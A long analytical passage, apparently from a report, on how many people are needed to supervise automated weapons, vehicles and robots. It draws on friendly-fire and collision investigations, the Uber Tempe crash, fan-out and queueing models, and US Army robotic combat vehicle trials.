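Freedom was a new ship with many mechanical faults, and a later ship with a crew of the same size might have done better. Freedom's record also does not show how its crew would cope with a missile hit. In 2022, GAO still listed the ships' ability to defend themselves and frequent failures of essential equipment as significant problems. A crew already tired from repairing ordinary breakdowns would have little capacity left to deal with battle damage.

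### Planned crews and actual crews

Sailors across the US surface fleet sleep too little, not only those on ships with small crews. Military Times (2023) reported that they averaged about five hours and 15 minutes of sleep a day, compared with a goal of at least seven and a half hours. Freedom's crew slept more than that a decade earlier, so the crew's small size cannot fully explain its fatigue.

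Many larger ships are also understaffed. Crew shortfalls rose from 8 to 15 per cent between 2016 and 2020, according to GAO figures in the Washington Examiner's *A sailor's life*. A 15 per cent shortfall would reduce the proposed damage-control team of 45 to about 38 before any casualties. In 2023, GAO found that the Navy had completed four of eight recommendations on crewing and fatigue, but still expected sailors to have trouble getting enough sleep until the Navy filled the crew gaps.

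Even a ship with a full crew list can be short of qualified sailors. The Navy counted some junior sailors as filling posts meant for senior ones, according to a GAO finding described by gCaptain. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) found that sailors assigned to a ship were sometimes working elsewhere or had too little training for their jobs. The review surveyed executive officers on more than 230 ships and submarines. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that most vessels had too few people to finish routine maintenance and repairs at sea.

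These shortages matter for damage control because sailors' repairs stop small defects from becoming serious. If nobody has time to fix a stuck valve in port, it will still be stuck if a missile hits the ship. Shortages can also add to the risk of fire in harbour. GAO's *Navy Ship Maintenance* (2025) reports 13 fires since 2008 on ships undergoing maintenance, including one in 2020 that did over $3 billion of damage. The Navy has since improved fire safety and had no more major fires, but the organisations responsible for it are short of staff, which leaves more of the prevention work to sailors with other duties.

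Planners can easily underestimate the crew a vehicle needs if they assume that every seat is filled and every soldier is fit, trained and rested. If each post in a three-person crew has a 10 per cent chance of being empty on a given day, the full crew is present only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). A two-person crew is complete more often, 81 per cent of the time, but if one soldier is missing, the other has to do everything.

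### Crews who are somewhere else

A remote crew survives a hit because it is not in the vehicle. Suppose 100 hits penetrate vehicles of the same kind, and in 40 cases (an invented figure) two fit people could repair the damage on the spot. The casualty figures come from the earlier model with separate injuries.

| Crew | Crew casualties | Vehicles the crew repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Three aboard | 60 | 36 |
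| Two aboard | 40 | 26 |
| Remote | 0 | 0 |

In this example, replacing a crew of three with a remote crew prevents 60 casualties and gives up 36 vehicles. Many armies would accept that for a cheap vehicle. For a scarce and expensive one, they might send a recovery team, which could save some of the 36 but would put people back in danger.

Remote crews also avoid much of the sleep problem. A fresh crew can take over the controls without travelling to the front, so Tibbetts's objections to relief crews mostly do not apply, though the army still has to provide the extra people. If a vehicle is beyond repair, its crew can take their experience to another one. However, someone else may have to guard a parked vehicle, because a remote crew watching through cameras cannot stop an enemy soldier from climbing onto it.

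The remote crew's main weakness is that it has no manual backup and knows only what the surviving sensors detect. If damage makes an automated gun swing towards the wrong target, a soldier aboard may be able to cut its power by hand. A remote operator has to send a command through the damaged vehicle's electronics. If the radio link has also failed, only the vehicle's built-in response can stop the gun.

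## What do accidents and friendly fire show about crew size?

Crews also lose control of machines that no enemy has damaged. Official investigators have closely examined several cases, including aircraft shot down by their own side, a ship collision and a death on a public road. The same questions apply to each case: how many people were supervising, what the automation did, who could have stopped it, and how much time they had. The supervisors ranged from one person to a warship's whole combat team.

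### Two people at a Patriot console

A Patriot battery is a ground-based air-defence unit whose computer tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire without further orders. In its control van, an officer and an assistant sit at adjoining consoles and see much the same radar picture. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members.

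The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft seemed to be heading for the battery. It did not answer an electronic request to identify itself, probably because its transponder had failed. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it.

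The second person at the console had no separate source of information. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of friendly air traffic. Their training had also focused on recognising threats in general rather than false alarms.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a commander who ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire. The system was set to fire automatically, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people in charge believed the system needed their approval to fire, but they could only supervise it and intervene to stop it.

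The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that operators had learned to trust the Patriot's software, which suggests automation bias. This trust was dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Suppose that each sortie passed one battery and that the software misclassified one friendly aircraft in 20,000 as a missile. It would have raised about two false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost one alarm in five would have been for a friendly aircraft, even though the software classified 99.995 per cent of friendly aircraft correctly.

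### A combat team with the wrong picture

The cruiser USS Vincennes had many more people watching when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner, but the captain had to authorize firing.

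The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the recorded data with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the team told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Someone suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged this, but the team did not pursue it. The captain made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat.

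The mistake was harder to catch because the large screens did not show altitude. A sailor had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether it was rising or falling. Most of the team heard the answer from a colleague instead of reading the numbers themselves. A large team can therefore depend on one person's reading as completely as a lone operator does.

The captain of a nearby US frigate, USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. His crew were not fighting gunboats, and he reached his judgement without hearing the Vincennes team's reports. A crew needs a second person who can judge independently, as he did, but he was on another ship and did not intervene before the Vincennes fired.

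In December 2024, more than 36 years later, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 from the Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. Both crew members survived. A missile also narrowly missed a second F/A-18. *The War Zone's How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the pressure on the crew. The carrier group had entered the Red Sea seven days earlier and had launched its first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen only hours before. The Houthis had answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

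The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) attributes the loss to a rapid series of mistakes after a long pattern of rushed training and equipment failures. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

According to Janes, Navy investigators blamed a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, as well as too little training with the rest of the group and poor cohesion across it. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when a colleague, including a superior, is making a mistake. The Gettysburg had plenty of people who might have done this. Another person would have helped only if they had known something the others had missed and been willing to press the point.

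The Navy released the findings along with investigations of three other mishaps on the same deployment, including a collision. Officials called all four mishaps preventable despite the pace of operations, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

### How a second helmsman added confusion

The trouble on the destroyer USS John S. McCain began when the captain gave an overworked sailor some help, although the bridge was not short of people. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports that 14 people were on the bridge when the ship entered the crowded Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August 2017, while The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain* (2017) puts the number at ten.

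At 5:19 a.m. the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the ship's speed at the same time. He ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the speed while the helmsman kept steering. This was a sensible response to high workload, but it went wrong in stages:

1. While transferring the speed control on a touch screen, the sailors also transferred the steering to the lee helmsman's station by accident. They also separated the controls for the two propellers, which normally moved together.
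2. The helmsman found that he could no longer steer and reported a loss of steering. The ship began to turn left.
3. The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The order passed through two officers to the lee helmsman, who slowed only the left propeller, so the ship turned left faster.
4. Three minutes later, a sailor at a backup station in the stern took over the steering. His controls were already set to 33 degrees left, and the rudder swung hard over.

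The destroyer crossed in front of the tanker Alnic MC, and the ships collided at 5:24, five minutes after the captain's order. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The steering had worked throughout, but the crew thought it had failed because they did not know which station controlled it.

PassageMaker reprints the 27 findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB found that pressing an emergency override button would have returned control to the helmsman's station and probably prevented the collision. It also found that nobody on the bridge was monitoring how the lee helmsman carried out his orders. The captain had divided the work without assigning anyone to check it.

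The ship's steering was in a backup mode that let one station take control without the other's agreement. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* notes that this mode removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. The touch screen also made mistakes more likely, and the written instructions did not explain how to transfer control. In 2019 the Navy announced it would replace touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones, according to Professional Mariner.

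Better training might have allowed the same number of people to recover. The lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console. A US Navy summary reports that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to use the controls during a steering failure. In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to weak training and inadequate procedures.

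Navy policy called for a larger, specialised team in such waters, but the captain chose not to call it up early because he wanted the crew to rest. He overruled three officers who raised this with him beforehand. The accident therefore can't be blamed simply on having too many people, since the specialists might have handled the controls better, or the captain might not have needed to move any controls in traffic. The case still shows that a second operator can make control worse if the crew cannot see who controls what, particularly when controls are moved in the middle of a difficult task.

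### Uber's change from two operators to one

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group removed a person from an automated test vehicle a few months before it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the case in detail. Uber was testing self-driving software that drove modified Volvo cars along mapped routes. A person in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

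Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people. The person in the driver's seat watched the road, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It had fitted a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter, and with one operator per car it could run more cars. The operator was supposed to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake.

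On the evening of 18 March 2018, the operator of an automated car was on her second lap of a route she had completed 73 times with the software driving. Her phone had been streaming a television programme for the entire 39 minutes the car had been on public roads. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

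A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The car was travelling at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
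| 1.5 | Switches to "other" and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Switches back to "bicycle", recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

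The software detected the woman in time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect them.

Uber had added the one-second delay before emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was meant to take over in that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not merely make it less severe. Uber had therefore relied on the operator to notice the danger before the car alerted her.

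The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time to avoid hitting her. That would have been enough for many drivers. The operator looked up about one second before impact, and the alert came a fifth of a second before impact. She missed the first of the four steps of control, and by the time she noticed the woman, she had no time for the other three.

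Even with the same inattentive operator, the crash might have been avoided or less severe if the Volvo's own emergency braking had been on. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because its radar and the radar in Uber's system could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance. Still, Uber had removed an automatic safeguard as well as the second operator.

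### What the NTSB concluded about the second operator

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

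The investigators concluded that removing the second operator had given the remaining one more to do and had taken away a safeguard. The extra work probably mattered little that night. The tablet's records show that the operator had not touched it for about 19 minutes before the crash, so note-taking did not distract her. But she had no colleague who might have seen the woman or objected to the phone.

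The investigators saw the second person partly as a way to remind the first of her responsibilities. This role differs from that of partners in the social loafing experiments, who monitored the same machine and each did less. A passenger who mostly looks at a laptop may be a poor lookout, but would very likely notice a colleague watching television for 39 minutes. Uber dismissed operators for using a phone and encouraged them to report one another, but an operator working alone had no colleague in the vehicle to report her.

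Each car already had a camera facing the operator, which could have provided some of this oversight. But supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's recordings before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB concluded that weak oversight made removing the second operator more harmful.

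Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car. The passenger now had an explicit duty to monitor the road and the software as well as take notes. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but did not say how much the second person or the camera would have achieved alone.

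### What the cases have in common

| Case | People supervising | What the automation did | Who could have stopped it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Two at the consoles | Classified an aircraft as a missile | The console crew | About one minute |
| Vincennes, 1988 | A full combat team | Tracked the airliner correctly | The captain, or someone able to persuade him | 3 min 40 s |
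| Gettysburg, 2024 | A full combat team | Supported a crew that misidentified a friendly jet | The captain, or someone able to persuade him | Minutes |
| John S. McCain, 2017 | 10 or 14 on the bridge | Let one station take the steering from another | Anyone at the controls who knew about the override | Five minutes |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | One | Failed to recognise a pedestrian and delayed braking | The operator | Two to four seconds if attentive |

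Crews of every size failed. In the military cases, the people present shared the false belief that a jet was a missile, an airliner was a fighter, or the steering had broken. A larger crew corrects such a belief only if at least one member has a reason to doubt it.

A simple model shows why adding people eventually stops helping. Suppose each crew member independently misjudges a friendly aircraft 5 per cent of the time, and any one of them can stop the shot. Suppose also that the display or a false report misleads everybody at once in one of every 1,000 cases.

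| People checking | All of them are wrong |
|---|---|
| One | 5.1% |
| Two | 0.35% |
| Three | 0.11% |
| Ten | 0.10% |

In the model, adding a second person removes most of the danger, but adding more people after the third makes almost no difference. Reducing the danger further requires correcting the display or giving someone another source of information. The model overstates the benefit of large crews because, in it, one doubter can always stop the shot. On the Vincennes, someone raised the right possibility, and on the McCain, three officers objected to the captain's plan, but neither changed the outcome.

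Time pressure made these problems worse, but crews with minutes to act did not clearly do better than crews with seconds. The McCain's bridge team had enough time to press the override button several times. They needed to know what it would do, just as the crew of the frigate Helge Ingstad needed to know that closing the hatches could save their ship. More time helps a crew that is gathering new information but may let a crew acting on a false belief make things worse.

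Training was weak in every military case, but the Tempe operator had completed hers, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor. Her case suggests that even a trained operator may stop supervising a machine after dozens of uneventful trips.

### Why accident reports cannot settle the question

None of these investigations can show what would have happened with a different crew. The Tempe crash comes closest because Uber had used both one- and two-person crews, but Uber also introduced the tablet around the time it changed the crew size and stopped carrying passengers soon afterwards. After the crash, it changed the crew, the cameras, the software and the emergency braking together, and cut the top speed from 45 to 25 mph, so even a perfect safety record since then could not show how much the second person contributed.

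The NTSB did consider whether extra people on the other ship, the tanker, would have helped in the Singapore Strait. The tanker had fewer people on its bridge than its owner's rules required, but the investigators thought it unlikely that more would have changed the outcome, because the destroyer turned across its path too suddenly. This judgement is hypothetical, but fairly safe because the tanker had so little time. It would be much harder to judge whether one more person on the Vincennes would have persuaded the captain to wait.

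Accident reports also leave out the crews who caught their mistakes. In the invented example below, each vehicle has ten dangerous errors a year. A lone operator catches 90 per cent of them and a crew of two catches 95 per cent.

| Crew | Vehicles | Dangerous errors | Caught | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Two | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |

A second crew member halves the risk of an accident, but accident reports alone can't show this because they omit the number of vehicles and the number of errors that crews caught. An investigator who read all 600 reports would instead find that five out of six accidents involved crews of two, and that the second person had failed to help in every one of those.

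When a crew member stops a gunner from firing on friendly forces, nobody opens an inquiry, so successful interventions can easily go unrecorded. The commander in Afghanistan who stopped his gunner from firing is on record only because his unit was promoting the screen that let him see the target. The Gettysburg's near miss with the second jet came to light in an investigation of the first.

Uber recorded its camera checks only when they revealed a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, but without the total number of checks, there is no way to tell how common violations were. The count also covers periods with one person in the car and periods with two, so it cannot show whether having a partner discouraged phone use.

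When operators took control from the software, the tablet prompted them to mark whether the situation had been potentially hazardous. Such a log captures interventions that an accident report would miss. But the log doesn't show whether an operator who braked for a pedestrian saved a life or braked just before the car would have. Engineers can estimate which happened by replaying the recorded data without the operator's action, much as Uber and Volvo did with the Tempe crash.

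In hindsight, the captain of the Sides was right about Flight 655, but one correct judgement does not show how often he would have dismissed a real attack. A fairer test would give crews of different sizes the same recorded incidents without telling them the outcomes, and would include real attacks so that a crew could not succeed by never firing.

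## How many AI-operated vehicles can one person supervise?

Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Many armed forces want to go further and have one person supervise several vehicles. Researchers use the term fan-out for the most vehicles one person can supervise without leaving any unattended for too long.

### How fan-out works

Fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it right. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combine them in a short formula:

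fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a vehicle runs alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While it runs, the operator can help four other vehicles for 30 seconds each, and gets back to the first one just as it needs help again. The fan-out is 120 ÷ 30 + 1, or five vehicles.

A higher fan-out does not always mean more gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. If the vehicle in the example drove at half speed, it might run alone for 240 seconds, and the fan-out would rise to nine. But nine vehicles at half speed would cover no more ground than five at full speed.

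A vehicle can also seem to be doing well when it is not. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that gets steadily closer to its target while heading into a dead end. People watching such robots often step in before the machine detects a problem. An operator supervising many vehicles has less chance to do this, and an armed vehicle that is tracking the wrong truck will not alert the operator if its software has high confidence in the target.

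### Why vehicles wait

The basic formula assumes that vehicles need help one after another and that the operator always notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding the time a vehicle spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each vehicle in the example waits 30 seconds before the operator attends to it, the fan-out falls from five to three (120 ÷ 60 + 1). A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another or has not noticed that this one needs help.

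Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting with 12 participants, most of them with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences in two 30-minute sessions, and had to change the plan 7 times in one session and 13 times in the other. Each used one of four versions of the software, ranging from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

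Queues caused an average wait of 35 seconds, compared with 264 seconds for unnoticed problems. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Adding the waits to the formula reduced the predicted number of aircraft per operator by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest for the system that fired unless vetoed, but it was still 36 per cent, so even operators with little left to do by hand failed to notice some problems.

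Operators had the most trouble with the version of the software that gave the most advice, which highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of their four aircraft, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that the operators were not controlling them effectively. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain.

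Cummings and Mitchell present even the corrected figure as an upper limit. Both formulas use averages, but real problems come in clusters. In the example, each vehicle needs attention for 30 seconds in every 150, or 20 per cent of the time. With five independent vehicles, two or more would need attention at once about 26 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for three vehicles. In combat, the vehicles are not independent, because an ambush may hit all of them together.

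Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. If each vehicle takes 20 per cent of an operator's time, five vehicles would keep the operator constantly busy, and the operator could supervise at most three while staying below 70 per cent.

More recent research suggests that a single figure for neglect time is not enough. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. If a vehicle can run alone for 120 seconds but its operator does not trust it and spends 30 seconds checking it after every 60, the fan-out is three instead of five. If the operator trusts it for 240 seconds, the vehicle spends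 two minutes waiting for help. As the gap between the robot's ability and the operator's estimate grows, the number of robots one person can actually handle falls further below the limit.

### A staffing rule that starts from safety

Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose rescue-robot research favoured two operators for one robot, came to a very different number. Their 2010 rule for safe staffing is

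people = vehicles + payloads + 1

Under this rule, one person moves each vehicle, one uses each payload (a camera, sensor or weapon that someone has to operate), and one more looks after safety for the whole group. Five vehicles with one gun each would need 11 people. With the times in the example, the fan-out formula would assign all five vehicles to one person.

The conditions behind the rule explain much of this difference. Murphy and Burke developed it from urban search and rescue, for unfamiliar tasks in which people work by looking through the robot's cameras. They considered the safety of bystanders and the team as well as the robot. In their method, they examine what each person has to watch, then determine which jobs the team could safely combine or automate. The rule is therefore a cautious starting point for a new system, and a mature system doing a familiar job may need fewer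 people.

*Gnirut* (2018) repeats Murphy and Burke's criticism that researchers often ignored safety and assumed that fewer people per robot was better. The paper then predicts, though not from trial results, that one person will soon manage five robots safely in all kinds of tasks.

Better automation does not remove the need for people to watch a vehicle's camera feed. After a mudslide killed 43 people in Washington State in 2014, a rescue-robot team brought small drones to map the area. Mapping needs little human input during the flight, but *Use of a Small Unmanned Aerial System for the SR-530 Mudslide Incident* (Murphy, Duncan and colleagues, 2016) reports that once the team was in the field, engineers also needed to watch flood work live. A similar need arose after a typhoon in the Philippines in 2013. A military scout vehicle could likewise follow a route by itself and still need someone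 to study its pictures.

In *Transitioning to Autonomy*, Murphy (2015) calls it a fallacy to compare the operator of several unmanned vehicles to an air traffic controller, who looks after many aircraft at once. People who favour high ratios often make this comparison. In an emergency, a controller only advises the pilot, who is on board, has different skills, and has been following events. A lone operator of several unmanned vehicles has no pilot to advise, and would have to switch from a map of the whole group to one vehicle's camera and take over within seconds. Murphy considers it unrealistic to assume that people can do this.

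### Should operators share their vehicles?

Two operators can each look after their own vehicles, or they can share all of them and help whichever vehicle needs it next. Sharing shortens the wait for help, because neither operator sits idle while the other's vehicles are waiting.

Queueing theory shows how large the gain could be. Assume that requests for help arrive at random and that the time each one takes also varies at random. If *b* is the share of time the operators are busy, the average wait, measured in average service times, is

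- *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) when each operator has a separate queue
- *b*² ÷ (1 − *b*²) when two operators share one queue

| Operators busy | Wait with separate queues | Wait with one shared queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 service times | 0.3 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 4.3 |

If operators are busy 80 per cent of the time and each request takes 30 seconds on average, sharing cuts the average wait from two minutes to about 53 seconds. The formulas overstate both waits for a small group of vehicles, because a vehicle already waiting cannot make another request.

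However, a delay of only three seconds per request would cancel nearly all of this gain. An operator who turns to an unfamiliar vehicle first has to find out where it is and what it was doing. If this lengthens the 30-second job to 33 seconds, the operators are busy 88 per cent of the time instead of 80, and the average wait in the shared queue rises to about 113 seconds.

Experiments with search robots have given mixed results, as one would expect if the gain and the loss are close in size. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009), pairs of operators controlled 24 robots. Pairs who split the robots, 12 each, searched a slightly larger area than pairs who shared all 24, but found no more victims. Earlier work by the same group found that 12 robots was at or beyond one person's limit for this task.

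A later comparison, *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010), found no clear advantage for either arrangement. *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2010) found that pairs who shared authority did better. Some of these pairs controlled every robot jointly, some had a main operator with an assistant, and some divided the robots between them. In both experiments, software that planned the robots' routes improved performance more clearly than reorganising the people did.

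Sharing also makes it less clear who is responsible for each vehicle, and two operators may each assume that the other is watching it. On the destroyer John S. McCain, sailors lost track of which station had the steering even though they were on the same bridge. A shared queue also doesn't help a vehicle until somebody notices its problem and adds it to the queue, and unnoticed problems caused the longest waits in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

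A compromise is to assign each vehicle to one operator and let a colleague help when that operator is overloaded. *Modeling teamwork in supervisory control of multiple robots* describes a computer model of pairs of operators controlling 24 robots. The model became significantly more accurate when it included this kind of backup, so people seem to help each other this way even without a formal shared queue.

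### Army trials with robotic combat vehicles

The US Army's trials of armed robots have used far more people than the fan-out formula suggests. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes an exercise at Fort Benning, Georgia, in October 2018. Two crews of five, one of soldiers and one of marines, took turns operating one armed robotic truck from another truck. An engineer drove the crewed truck both times. Of the other four, one commanded, one operated a long-range scouting sensor, one moved the robot, and one controlled its gun.

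The robot's software could detect possible targets and keep the gun pointed at one a person had selected. The commander then authorised the engagement, and the gunner pulled the trigger. Moving the robot was a separate job from using its weapon, so the person looking at the target did not also have to steer.

In 2020, the Army tried two modified Bradleys at Fort Carson that together controlled four robots. *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* (Lacdan, 2020) reports that each Bradley carried six soldiers. Two operated the Bradley, and the other four worked in pairs, with one soldier driving a robot and the other operating its machine gun.

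*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports that the four robot crews reached the qualifying gunnery score in 23 of 28 engagements. The least experienced crew reached it in only three of seven, because it was slow to identify and destroy targets. Two people could therefore shoot effectively with one robot, at least on a range, but nobody tested whether one person could.

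The soldiers made little use of the automation and did many tasks by hand. The robots' drivers rated the vehicles' autonomous abilities at an average of 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Brewer and colleagues suggest that technical faults and a low speed limit in autonomous mode were partly to blame. An official told Lacdan that the sensors could not distinguish a small puddle from one eight feet deep. One operator said that two people could handle the workload, but that the frantic pace of working with all-round cameras was challenging.

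The Army's 2024 trial showed that even two operators per robot may not be enough. Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* reports that, after earlier tests in California, Army leaders expected one control vehicle to manage two robots. Each vehicle would carry five soldiers: a driver and two pairs of robot operators. In July 2024, a cavalry platoon tried to run four robots from two control vehicles, found this inadequate, and added a third vehicle.

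The article's subheading says that the unit wanted three control vehicles for every two robots, but the text describes three for four robots. If each control vehicle still carried five soldiers, which the Army did not confirm, the total rose from 10 soldiers to 15, or from 2.5 to 3.75 per robot.

The Army expected its early robots to have little autonomy, so soldiers would have to drive them remotely. A vehicle that needs constant steering has a neglect time close to zero, so one person can operate only one (a fan-out of one), even without also having to look for targets. These trials are therefore poor evidence about vehicles that can drive themselves well, but they do show that a staffing plan can look sufficient in one test and prove inadequate in the next.

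The Army's crews were closer to Murphy and Burke's rule. The crew at Fort Benning had two vehicles and two payloads, the gun and the scouting sensor. The rule gives five people for this arrangement, and the Army used five. In a concept that Huang and colleagues studied, seven people in a crewed vehicle ran that vehicle and two robots. The rule also gives seven if each of the three vehicles has one payload. These matches do not prove that the rule is right, because the Army may have assigned people to jobs in much the same way. The 2024 plan had one person fewer in each control vehicle than the rule gives, assuming that the control vehicle had no payload of its own.

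Robots can protect soldiers even if they don't reduce the number needed to operate the vehicles. In the 2020 trial, 12 soldiers operated two control vehicles and four robots, and the robots went in front with no one inside. But a hit on one control vehicle could incapacitate six soldiers and leave two undamaged robots without operators.

### Can one person direct a swarm?

Research on swarms has produced much higher ratios. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a study for DARPA in which one person managed 100 ground and air robots in an urban setting. The article's headline is more definite than the study's own title, which is phrased as a question.

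Nobody can give 100 robots individual attention. Looking at each camera for one second would take 100 seconds, and by then the first picture would be well out of date. An operator can manage that many only by giving orders to groups and relying on software to divide the work. If the 100 robots form five groups, the operator has five groups to follow, so the useful ratio is closer to one to five. The operator can tell whether a group has reached the right street, but not what each robot's camera shows.

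Reported ratios of vehicles to operators can also leave out staff who help watch the vehicles. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports on 16 search missions with real robots. The operators said they paid little attention to the robots' safety because other staff were watching the robots. One operator thought four robots would be the limit for a half-hour mission, even with that help.

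Studies of driving give lower figures than the swarm research. Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, used records of how long people took to understand and fix problems with semi-autonomous vehicles. She concluded that one operator could control two vehicles in desert or woodland, though keeping the operator aware of what each vehicle was doing remained a problem. IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* reports a study that recommended five self-driving vehicles per remote supervisor, but those vehicles were unarmed and had no enemy trying to mislead them.

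| Case | People and vehicles | What the people did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingman, 2018 | 5 people, 1 crewed truck and 1 robot | Drove, scouted, aimed and authorised fire | Live-fire exercise |
| Fort Carson, 2020 | 12 people, 2 Bradleys and 4 robots | Drove and fired each robot in pairs | Live-fire exercise |
| Army platoon, 2024 | Probably 15 people, 3 control vehicles and 4 robots | Drove and operated the robots remotely | Field exercise |
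| Cummings and Mitchell | 1 person, 4 aircraft | Changed plans and fired or vetoed weapons | Simulation |
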